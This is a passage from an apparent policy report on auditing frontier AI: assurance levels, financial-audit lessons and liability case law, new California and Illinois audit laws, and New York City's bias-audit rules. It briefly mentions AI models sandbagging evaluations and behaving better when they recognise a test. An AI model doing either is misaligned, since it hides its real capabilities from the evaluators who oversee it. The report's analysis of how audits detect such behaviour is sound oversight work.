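| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
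| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Very roughly, they estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 a million dollars or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

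They place current testing at or below the bottom of this scale. Most evaluators they surveyed had the same access as ordinary users, tested a model once, and paid little attention to how the company was run. They wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist, but also counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. These statements are hard to reconcile unless AAL-1 is only a first step towards auditing as they define it. They more or less accept this, conceding that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

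The concession matters because AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", the same name accountants use for their lower level of assurance. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. Under ISAE 3000, a company's written statements can't replace other evidence that the practitioner could reasonably expect to obtain, even for limited assurance. An accountant who gave limited assurance on a developer's test results would therefore have to check at least some of them against the underlying records. An AAL-1 report could involve less checking than that, and a reader who knew the term from accountancy would expect too much of it.

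The levels also combine confidence with scope. In accountancy, moving from limited to reasonable assurance makes the practitioner surer about the same subject, but moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 usually brings in more of the company as well. Brundage and colleagues have a good reason for widening the scope. Auditors can be right about the part they examined and wrong about the risk, which the paper calls abstraction error. For example, a developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model with fewer safeguards has access to the company's code. But the accountants' two levels work better for a developer that only wants more certainty about one narrow claim, such as a score on 40 hacking tasks, because moving up an AAL usually widens the audit too.

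Readers also can't infer a report's level from access alone. METR had extensive access inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, but AAL-2 would also require METR to base its conclusions mainly on direct evidence gathered over months. Evaluators could state which level they think they reached and explain why, so that readers don't have to guess.

### Lessons from financial audit

Brundage and colleagues treat financial auditing as an example to follow and a warning. They compare a developer's system card with a company's financial statements, and its safeguards with the internal controls that an auditor tests. The comparison is useful because it leaves the developer responsible for stating its own results and the outsider responsible for checking them.

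The warning comes mostly from the Enron case. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting, so it had a financial reason to keep Enron happy and was auditing some of its own advice. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI auditors should keep assurance strictly separate from consulting and that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the companies they audit. Some AI evaluators would find this separation awkward, since developers often want advice from the same people who know how to test a model for biological risks.

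Another safeguard limits how much of a firm's income may come from one client. Accountancy rules typically treat 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees as a warning sign. An evaluator paid equally by five developers would get 20 per cent of its income from each, and would need at least seven to get below 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues think AI might need a higher limit because so few companies build frontier models. An evaluator could also take on other kinds of client, or someone other than the developer could pay. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternative payment models by the end of 2026.

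Even good rules can produce bad audits. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly complained of auditors who tick boxes and pay too little attention to detail. Audits also have a poor record of detecting fraud, although much of the public believes that this is their purpose. Brundage and colleagues call the difference between what people expect and what auditors undertake to do the "expectations gap". The gap may well be wider for AI evaluations, because the public has had a century to learn what a financial audit is. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings personally seems to have improved financial audits, and AI evaluators could adopt this practice immediately.

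### The objection that no standards exist

The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants, and industry groups have objected that recognised standards for AI audits do not yet exist. Many people who favour outside scrutiny agree. According to Kalkar and colleagues, legislators acknowledge the lack of standards in many American bills on independent verification, even as states such as California prepare to register AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues admit that no set of auditing criteria for frontier AI is both universally accepted and detailed enough. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few existing resources cover both how people build an AI system and what it does in use, and that few come with evidence that they work in practice.

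The usual reply is that standards grow out of practice, and the history of accountancy supports this. In 1938, investigators found that about $19 million of the assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had not checked the stock in the warehouses or asked customers to confirm what they owed, and the profession did not generally require either step. The following year, the American Institute of Accountants made both normal procedure. If companies had waited for complete standards before hiring auditors, nobody would have learned which procedures were missing.

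The same case shows the reply's weakness. Investors in McKesson & Robbins had relied on an audit that met the customs of its day but failed to detect that about a fifth of the company's reported assets were fake. Practice does produce standards, but often after a disaster, and Brundage and colleagues hope the AI field can develop them without one. Evaluators also learn very little from one another if each works under a confidential contract and publishes only a summary. OpenAI offered its 2026 playbook as a contribution to emerging standards. Such documents are useful, but a developer's account of what makes a good outside evaluation shouldn't be the only one.

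Part of the disagreement arises because "standards" can mean either rules for the practitioner's work or criteria for judging what is examined. Rules for the work already exist, such as ISAE 3000, and what is missing is mostly criteria. The objection is strong against an "AI audit" that promises to establish whether a model is safe, because there are no agreed criteria for that. It is much weaker against a practitioner who follows ISAE 3000 and concludes only that a developer has reported its test results completely and correctly, since the developer can write suitable criteria for that claim in a few pages.

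## Checking who is liable if the report is wrong

A careless auditor can lose clients, pay a fine or lose in court. But most people who read an auditor's opinion couldn't sue over it, and most readers of AI evaluations would probably find it even harder to sue.

### The client and its lenders

The client has the simplest claim. Its contract with the audit firm normally requires reasonable care, and it can sue for losses caused by carelessness. If the client has failed, its liquidator can sue on its behalf. The liquidators of Carillion, a British construction company that collapsed in 2018, claimed £1.3 billion from its auditor, KPMG. KPMG settled the claim in 2023 for an undisclosed sum.

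Lenders and investors have no contract with the auditor, so they must persuade a court that the auditor owed them a duty of care anyway. The leading American judgment on this is Cardozo's *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), from New York's highest court. Touche, Niven & Co. had certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1.07 million when it was insolvent. A Stern employee had added about $707,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger by hand, and a junior accountant at the audit firm included them in the total, assuming someone would check them later. The auditors supplied 32 certified copies of the balance sheet. They knew Stern would show the copies to lenders, but not which lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one copy when it lent Stern money, and lost that money when Stern went bankrupt.

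A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.32 for negligence. Cardozo agreed that the evidence supported a finding of carelessness, but the court held that the auditors had owed Ultramares no duty to be careful. Such a duty could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" for a single blunder. But the court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim. As EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* explains, auditors could still be liable to third parties for negligence so gross that it amounted to fraud.

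Later courts allowed a few more claimants to sue. According to a survey on LawNet, several American states follow a "near-privity" rule, which requires the claimant and the accountant to have a relationship almost as close as a contract. Among other things, the accountant must have known that the client would use the accounts for a particular purpose.

Other states follow section 552 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. Under section 552, someone who carelessly gives false information in the course of business is liable only to the person or limited group they meant to guide, or knew their client meant to guide. The loss must come from justified reliance on the information in the transaction they had in mind, or a very similar one. If an auditor knows that a company will use its accounts to get a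 bank loan, the bank that lends can sue, even if the auditor never learned the bank's name, but a trade supplier who happens to see the same accounts and extends credit can't.

The California Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). Investors who had bought into Osborne Computer shortly before it failed sued its auditor. The court held that an auditor owes no general duty of care to anyone but the client, although people within section 552 can sue over careless misstatements. It thought that wider liability would be out of proportion to the auditor's fault, and that investors like these could protect themselves by doing their own checks. A further reason, from a judgment excerpted in Harvard's *B. Economic Harm*, is that the client supplies the information and decides who sees the finished report.

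That last reason is weaker for many AI evaluators, because an organisation that runs its own tests and publishes the results on its own website controls both the information and who sees it.

The people an auditor meant to guide can include regulators. In *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court* (1998), California's insurance commissioner had sued an insurance company's auditor. The California Court of Appeal let the claim proceed because insurers had to file their audit reports with the commissioner and the auditor knew this.

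### Shareholders and buyers of new shares

British law gives little protection even to shareholders, for whom auditors formally write their reports. The main authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. According to E-Law Resources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*, Fidelity's accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when it had lost more than £400,000.

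Caparo sued the auditors and lost. The judges held that a duty arose only if the loss was foreseeable, the relationship between the parties was close enough, and it was fair, just and reasonable to impose one. Parliament had required audits so that shareholders as a body could supervise the managers, but Caparo had used the accounts to decide whether to buy more shares. The auditors did not know of Caparo's plans.

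The United States has a much stricter rule when companies sell new securities to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, the document that describes the offering, contains a material misstatement. If the misstatement is in a part that an accountant certified, they can sue the accountant without proving carelessness or, usually, that they read the statement. The accountant avoids liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the figures.

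If an investor buys 1,000 shares at the offering price of $20 and sells them at $12 before suing, the damages are $8,000. If the accountant proves that the misstatement did not cause $3 of the per-share loss, the damages drop to $5,000.

In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a builder of bowling alleys sold bonds using inaccurate figures and then went bankrupt. An accountant at its audit firm, Peat Marwick, had checked for changes since the audited accounts by asking the managers questions and accepting their answers. The court held that this was not a reasonable investigation. An AI reviewer who only discusses test results with a developer's staff would have the same difficulty showing that their investigation was reasonable.

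Congress could be strict because it limited the claim in other ways. Only people who bought securities issued under that registration statement can sue, and they can't recover more than the offering price, so Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability hardly applies. Section 11 also covers other experts who agree in writing to be named and whose profession gives authority to what they say. If an AI developer included an evaluator's report in a registration statement with the evaluator's consent, the evaluator could face the same claim.

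### Regulators, reputation and Arthur Andersen

Regulators can punish auditors even if no investor sues. In the United States, the PCAOB can fine a firm or revoke its registration, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can bar accountants from practising before it. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council fined KPMG £21 million in 2023 over its Carillion audits. None of that money compensated Carillion's creditors. Discipline can deter careless work, but a reader who lost money by relying on an audit report still needs their own legal claim to recover it.

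Lost clients and a criminal conviction destroyed Arthur Andersen, not damages, although its collapse is often told as a story about auditors' liability. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. A few weeks later, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and clients began to leave. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and hundreds of public companies had found other auditors by the time a jury convicted it in June. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The fine was only $500,000. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had misdirected the jury.

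Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion in settlements, mostly from banks that had helped Enron arrange its finances. Enron's auditor, Andersen, and its international organisation paid only about $100 million of this. Andersen lost its business because it was prosecuted and companies no longer wanted its name on their accounts.

Fear for its reputation gives an AI evaluator a reason to be careful only if someone is likely to discover its mistakes. Enron's bankruptcy led investigators to examine its auditor's files, but an evaluator that missed a dangerous capability might never learn of its mistake.

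### Who could sue an AI evaluator?

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model cannot break into a hospital network. Criminals then use the model to break into one, and the attack costs the hospital $40 million. Several people might want to sue the evaluator.

| Who lost money | Possible claim against the evaluator | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Breach of contract | Any limit on liability in the contract |
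| A bank that lent to the developer, to which the evaluator had addressed its report | Careless misstatement | Proof that the bank relied on the report |
| An insurer that found the report on a public website | Careless misstatement | The evaluator didn't know about the insurer or its policies |
| The hospital the criminals attacked | Negligence in a service meant to protect others | Whether any duty existed, and whether better testing would have prevented the attack |

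No court seems to have decided such a case, so the table is an inference from the accountancy rules. Much like Ultramares, the insurer is one of an unknown number of readers making decisions the evaluator knew nothing about. The bank has the best claim of the three outsiders. Under assurance standards, practitioners should identify the intended users of their reports, and doing this well also makes it easier for those users to show that the evaluator owed them a duty.

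The duty may be wider if people are physically hurt, for example if patients die because the hospital's systems are down. American courts sometimes hold people who take on a safety service liable to strangers injured by their carelessness. In 2011, contaminated melons from a Colorado farm killed 33 people, weeks after a food safety auditor gave the farm's packing shed 96 points out of 100 and rated it "superior". Victims sued the audit company, and judges in different states disagreed about whether the company owed them a duty.

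Even if the evaluator owed the claimant a duty of care, the claimant has to prove carelessness. A court would probably compare the evaluator's work with what competent evaluators do, but competent practice is hard to establish in a field with few agreed standards. Missing an ability is not in itself careless, because an evaluator who made a serious effort at elicitation and checked for sandbagging might still get a low score from a very capable model. An evaluator who ignored records showing that half the attempts had crashed would find it much harder to defend the result.

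The bank must also show that it relied on the report, meaning that it read the report, would have acted differently without it, and reasonably trusted it on this point. This would be hard to show if the loan officer saw only a news headline. The attacked hospital's staff had never heard of the evaluator, and it was the developer who relied on the report.

That makes causation difficult. The hospital would have to show that a careful evaluator would have found the ability, that the developer would then have withheld the model or added safeguards, and that the criminals had no adequate substitute. Suppose these have chances of 70, 80 and 80 per cent, each assuming that the ones before it are true. Together they have a chance of

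0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45

or 45 per cent. Civil courts usually require proof that something is more likely than not. Each link meets that standard, but the chain as a whole falls just short. Judges rarely do this sum, and may consider each link separately, but it gives an idea of how much evidence a claimant would need. The evaluator could also argue that the criminals caused the harm, although that defence is weaker when an attack is the very danger the evaluator was hired to look for.

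If the hospital overcame these obstacles, the damages could far exceed the evaluator's assets. A non-profit with $5 million in the bank can't pay a $40 million judgment. The hospital would do better to sue the developer, which has more money and made the decision to release the model.

The developer itself could sue if an evaluator wrongly reported that a model was dangerous and the release slipped by three months. It would have a contract to sue on and sales forecasts to prove its loss. An evaluator worried about lawsuits might therefore be more afraid of a false alarm than of missing a danger, even though missing a danger is worse for public safety.

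The US government has generally kept its immunity from claims for misrepresentation, so someone who relied on a careless report by CAISI, a government evaluator, would probably have no case.

### What disclaimers can do

Evaluators can reduce their risk of liability by including caveats in their reports. Caveats such as those in METR's Opus 5.5 report describe the work and do not exclude liability, but they would make it hard for a reader to show that it was reasonable to treat the report as a guarantee.

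An outright disclaimer can prevent liability altogether. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the bank's customers could pay its debts. The bank gave a favourable answer "without responsibility", and the customer later became insolvent. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement can create liability even without a contract, but the agency lost because the bank had disclaimed responsibility. British courts now also consider whether such a disclaimer is reasonable, and no disclaimer protects a person who lies.

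Auditors use disclaimers too. In 2002, a Scottish court allowed the Royal Bank of Scotland to pursue a claim against the auditors of a company it had lent to, because the auditors had known that the bank would receive the accounts and had not disclaimed responsibility to it. British audit reports now usually state that the auditor accepts responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body. An AI report with similar wording is therefore no worse than an audit in this respect, but a reader outside the named group should assume that the evaluator accepts no responsibility to them.

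The more important liability terms are often in the contract between the developer and the evaluator, which outsiders seldom see. The contract may cap what the evaluator would have to pay, or require the developer to cover the cost of claims that others bring against the evaluator. An evaluator could publish those two clauses without revealing anything about the model.

### What the new state laws say

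California's AB 1405 and SB 813 became law in September 2026. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state before auditing the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The auditor first gets written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. For accountants, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates instead.

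Auditors must also sign and date a statement that they followed the law's requirements. A false statement could help someone prove a claim under ordinary law, but AB 1405 sets no fines for auditors and creates no new right to damages. Voluntary capability evaluations that don't assess compliance with state law seem to fall outside AB 1405.

SB 813 deals with "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state designates for their expertise in assessing risk. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analysed in April 2025, went much further. It would have let a private body certify a model, and the certificate would have protected everyone from the developer to the end user against claims for injury or property damage, unless they had caused the harm intentionally. The committee gave the example of a company that notices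 serious faults in a certified self-driving system, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued the company or the developer, and the certifier's only penalty would have been losing its designation.

The bill's author agreed to replace this protection with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken care unless evidence showed otherwise. Legislators later removed that too. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can still show a jury its audit, but the jury can decide that the audit was worthless. The state must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and incompetence. As in AB 1405, an injured person gets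 no new claim against the auditor.

Illinois' SB 315 would require annual audits of the largest developers from 2028. The version that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the lead auditor to sign the report to certify its results, but no clause attaches liability to that signature. The civil penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to large developers, and only the Attorney General can seek them. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers developers but not their auditors.

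The Illinois General Assembly also ruled out private lawsuits for violations of the act, but left rights under other laws intact. Somebody who relied on a careless audit would therefore need a claim based on a contract or section 552. They might argue, as the insurance commissioner did in California, that the auditor meant to guide the state officials who receive the report, but officials who act on an AI report will rarely lose money themselves. The signature still identifies a person whose reputation is at stake.

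According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a discussion draft of a federal bill would have a government centre license verification organisations and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke its rules. Licensing would allow stronger discipline, but it would not compensate anyone either.

### Would liability make evaluations more credible?

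People who want evaluators to be liable argue mainly from incentives. An evaluator pays for extra testing but bears little of the harm from a missed danger, so it may test too little. The threat of damages gives it a reason to take that harm into account. Accepting liability also makes an evaluator's promise to be careful more believable, because a careful organisation can expect to pay less in damages than a careless one. And if a developer presses an evaluator to soften a finding, the evaluator can reply that it can't afford the damages it might owe.

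The judges in *Bily* rejected wider liability for auditors. They were not convinced that a duty to more readers would lead firms to review accounts more thoroughly and supervise their staff more closely. Alexi's *What is the effect of a liability-imposing rule of liability for auditors* quotes the passage from *Bily* that sets out this argument.

Some technology companies also want AI auditors to face legal consequences. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405 and asked for a framework that made auditors "subject to reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. The demand is reasonable, but groups that oppose an audit law also have an interest in conditions that few auditors could meet.

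Opponents of liability think it would leave the field with fewer and more timid evaluators. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest accountancy firm in the United States, went bankrupt in 1990 because of lawsuits, and AI evaluators are much smaller. Many are non-profits that do the work because they think it is important, and their boards might decide that testing for weapons abilities isn't worth the risk. The evaluators that survived would probably be large firms or those with a developer's promise to cover their losses, and that promise would make them more dependent on the developer.

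The House of Lords accepted an argument of this kind in *The Nicholas H* (1995). A surveyor for a classification society, a non-profit body that inspects ships for safety, had let a ship with a cracked hull sail after temporary repairs. It sank within days with cargo worth $6.2 million. The shipowner paid the cargo owners $500,000, and they sued the society for the remaining $5.7 million. The judges assumed that the surveyor had been careless but held, by four to one, that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. They noted that the society worked to protect lives and ships at sea, and feared that liability would make such societies defensive and reluctant to survey the riskiest ships. An AI evaluator could similarly argue that liability would make it reluctant to test the riskiest models. But the ruling left the cargo owners without compensation for the $5.7 million, even on the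 assumption that the surveyor had been careless.

Liability could also make reports less informative. A lawyer would advise an evaluator to replace "we think this model is below the threshold" with "we ran 40 tasks and the model solved 18". The second is safer for the evaluator because it leaves out the judgement that readers most need. Evaluators might also add so many general warnings that readers could not tell which ones mattered.

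### Insurance and caps

Insurance is one answer to the worry about small evaluators. Auditors, doctors and surveyors buy insurance against negligence claims, and an insurer that charges careless practitioners more gives them a reason to improve. But insurers set prices from past claims, and AI evaluators have hardly any. The largest possible losses are also far greater than the cost of an audit. The Illinois act counts a risk as catastrophic if, among other things, a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in property damage, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic AI audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

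If one audit in 1,000 contains a careless mistake that leads to a $1 billion loss for which the evaluator is liable, the expected cost per audit is $1 million, which is more than the fee. If the rate is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $100,000, or between a sixth and a third of the fee. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so an insurer would probably refuse unlimited cover or charge a great deal for it.

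A cap makes liability affordable for the evaluator. If liability is capped at ten times the fee and one audit in 1,000 leads to a claim for the full amount, the expected cost is 1 per cent of the fee. Several countries already allow limits for financial auditors. German law caps liability for ordinary negligence at €16 million in audits of listed companies. British companies can agree a limit with their auditor if the shareholders approve, although a court can raise a limit that is unfairly low.

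A cap would leave most of a large loss unpaid, but that matters less if the developer remains fully liable, as it does under the final version of California's SB 813. The evaluator's liability then serves mainly to keep it careful, and even $3 million would seriously threaten most evaluators. It might be sensible to cap an evaluator's liability for careless errors in what it did and found, limit that liability to users named in the report, and set no cap for fraud. Honest opinions on uncertain questions would need some protection, or evaluators would stop giving them.

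### Is liability part of what makes an audit?

Liability supports assurance, but the IAASB's five elements imply that it isn't part of the definition. Caparo couldn't recover its losses from Fidelity's auditors in court, yet nobody concluded that Fidelity's accounts were unaudited. Government audit offices such as the US Government Accountability Office also do audits, although a disappointed reader has little chance of suing them. Liability doesn't make other work an audit either, since a laboratory may owe its client damages for a careless test.

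A capability evaluation could meet every requirement of an assurance engagement even if no outsider could sue over it. But readers would have more reason to trust it if the evaluator accepted some responsibility for mistakes.

Readers with enough at stake can seek the right to rely on a report without waiting for a court or legislature to grant it. In company takeovers, a buyer or bank that wants to depend on somebody else's report often asks for a reliance letter, in which the report's author agrees that the buyer or bank may rely on it, usually with liability capped at a fixed sum. A hospital or insurer could ask an AI evaluator for the same thing. The evaluator might well refuse, and the hospital or insurer would then know that it was using the report at its own risk.

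## Bias testing put through the same checks

Bias tests measure something simpler than dangerous capabilities, and people have called them audits for longer. The name comes partly from a tradition unrelated to accountancy.

### The audit study

Social scientists use "audit study" for an experiment that looks for discrimination. The researchers send out matched applicants who differ in one trait that shouldn't matter, such as race. In early studies, pairs of actors asked about the same flat or job. Later researchers mostly used invented résumés. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, under names that sounded either white or Black. Employers responded to 9.7 per cent of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.5 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. Because the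 researchers assigned the names at random, better qualifications couldn't explain the gap.

People have audited software for bias since at least the 1980s, when American Airlines extended its flight booking program to other airlines. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of any search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this was the "competitive raison d'etre for having created the system in the first place". Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues discussed the case in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014) and adapted the audit study to websites. In one of their designs, programs called sock puppets pose as users. A researcher could give two sock puppets the same browsing history but different apparent races, then compare the job adverts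 each receives.

An audit study lacks almost everything an accountant would expect of an audit. Nobody engages the researchers, and the employers don't know about the study, so no responsible party makes a statement for anyone to check. The finding usually concerns employers in general and wouldn't tell an applicant whether a particular company discriminates. None of this counts against the method, because social scientists never offered it as assurance. The secrecy is also useful, since an employer who knew about the test might treat the applicants more fairly. AI evaluators similarly worry that a model might behave better if it recognises a test.

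Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) use "audit" more narrowly in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, where outside work does not count if the testers lacked adequate access to the system. They add that journalists who test algorithms from outside usually call the result an analysis or an investigation. This narrower use is sensible where readers expect assurance, but social scientists have used the word their own way for decades and have no obvious reason to stop.

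### What New York City requires

The best-known bias audits belong to a third type, created by New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (City of New York, 2021) contains the law and the detailed rules from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it.

Employers and employment agencies may not use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit of it within the past year. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

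Any person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement can be the auditor. The rules exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or has a significant financial interest in either. The rules do not require a licence, training or experience.

The auditor has to calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio for a tool that selects candidates. If the tool scores them instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which comes to 23 ratios in one of the city's sample audits.

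Before it uses the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but this law doesn't require the employer to provide one.

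### What an impact ratio can and cannot show

Suppose an employer's software selects 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women for interview. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the women's impact ratio, which is their rate divided by the highest group's, is 0.75. The "four-fifths rule", a guideline that has long influenced American hiring, treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group whether or not the employer intended it. The employer would have reached 0.80 by selecting eight more women. But the guideline is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of the city's bias audits.

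New York City's law does not include the guideline or any other pass mark. Under the law, the employer must publish the 0.75 but can keep using the software. In one of the city's sample audits, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33.

That sample has only 12 Asian women, so the 0.33 could easily be due to chance. The ratio alone doesn't show this. With 500 men and 400 women, a gap of 10 percentage points would arise by chance about once in 500 times if the software treated the sexes alike. If it selected 20 of 50 men and 12 of 40 women, the ratio would still be 0.75 and the gap still 10 points, but a gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The formula also compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. When an auditor divides applicants into 14 combinations of race and sex, a tiny group may have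 the highest rate by chance and lower all the other groups' ratios.

An impact ratio can't explain the gap either. The software might penalise women, or more of the men might have the experience the job requires. Matched résumés would help separate these explanations, but the city doesn't ask for them.

### The parties and the formula

An accountant would find the parties fairly easy to identify. The employer is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner, and the intended users are mainly job applicants. The law is meant to help applicants decide whether to apply or ask for another process. It also settles some matters that AI developers mostly settle for themselves, such as whether to test at all and who is too close to the company to do the testing.

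The law places no duties on the vendor, even though the vendor usually built the software and holds much of the data. In one of the city's examples, the employer asks the vendor for a bias audit, and the vendor gives the auditor data from several employers. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted audits with the same results, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies had published figures from the same underlying analyses. Pooling may explain this and can be legal, but an applicant to JetBlue would want to know how the tool treats JetBlue's own applicants.

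Even without a pass mark, a practitioner could give assurance by concluding that an employer had calculated its ratios in accordance with the city's rules. Auditors likewise give opinions on accounts without judging whether the profit is large enough. No developer has yet set a capability threshold with a formula as definite as the city's.

Even so, auditors interpret the formula differently. Each group is compared with the best-performing one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 per cent of the audits they studied. They trace this mostly to disagreement about which groups can serve as the comparison. The rules let an auditor leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Suppose the software selects 50 per cent of white applicants, 42 per cent of Black applicants and 70 per cent of a very small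 third group. The Black applicants' ratio is 0.60 if the third group is the comparison and 0.84 if the white applicants are, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether the software reaches the four-fifths threshold.

The median causes a different problem for tools that score people, because it can hide disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 and 70 of those are men, the women's selection rate is 6 per cent against the men's 14, a ratio of 0.43. Employers choose their own cut-off scores, so Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

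The criteria are also incomplete for many applicants, because they cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy. Applicants don't learn how the employer's human recruiters perform either, so a woman who reads that the software has a ratio of 0.75 might ask for a human reviewer and get one whose ratio would be 0.6 if anyone had measured it.

### Where the numbers come from

An auditor needs data from the employer or the vendor to do the calculation. As Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the city's rules specify what to calculate but leave much of the rest to the auditor or a future standard-setter, including how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can leave certain periods out of the data as long as it discloses this. An auditor who receives a spreadsheet of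 900 applicants can therefore do the required calculation without finding out whether there were actually 1,400.

An assurance practitioner would have to look into that. The minimum work the city's rules require is much closer to agreed-upon procedures, although the city doesn't ask bias auditors to warn readers that the audit gives no assurance.

Employers normally have to use historical data, records of the tool's decisions about real people. If they don't have enough for a statistically significant audit, they can use test data and explain where it came from. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16 per cent used test data. For the other 9 per cent, the researchers couldn't tell which kind was used.

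Some of the test data was close to worthless. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores don't systematically differ between groups, so testing with them would probably show little bias in any software. Another dataset gave every group the same selection rate.

Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. Many people don't state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits lacked one or both for some applicants. In several audits, the people with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group and assuming the software had selected either none or all of them.

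In the earlier example, suppose another 100 people applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be

120 ÷ (400 + 100) = 24 per cent

If it selected them all, the rate would be

(120 + 100) ÷ (400 + 100) = 44 per cent

With the men's rate at 40 per cent, the impact ratio could therefore be anything from 0.60 to 1.10. The published figure of 0.75 is correct for the people it covers, but it is weak evidence about whether the software is biased.

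Seventy per cent of the published ratios for which the researchers could make this calculation could have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants of unknown race or sex resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how often the tool selected people who hadn't stated their race or sex, though the city doesn't require them to.

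The 2 per cent rule also lets auditors leave small groups out of the ratio calculations. It is meant to prevent misleading ratios from tiny samples, but it depends on a group's share of the applicants, not its size. An auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 among 100,000 applicants, which is plenty for a reliable calculation, but not a group of four among the 168 people in the city's "culture fit" sample. The auditor must still publish an excluded group's numbers and selection rate, so readers can work out the ratio themselves. In practice, the excluded groups are mostly Indigenous people, about whom readers already have the least information.

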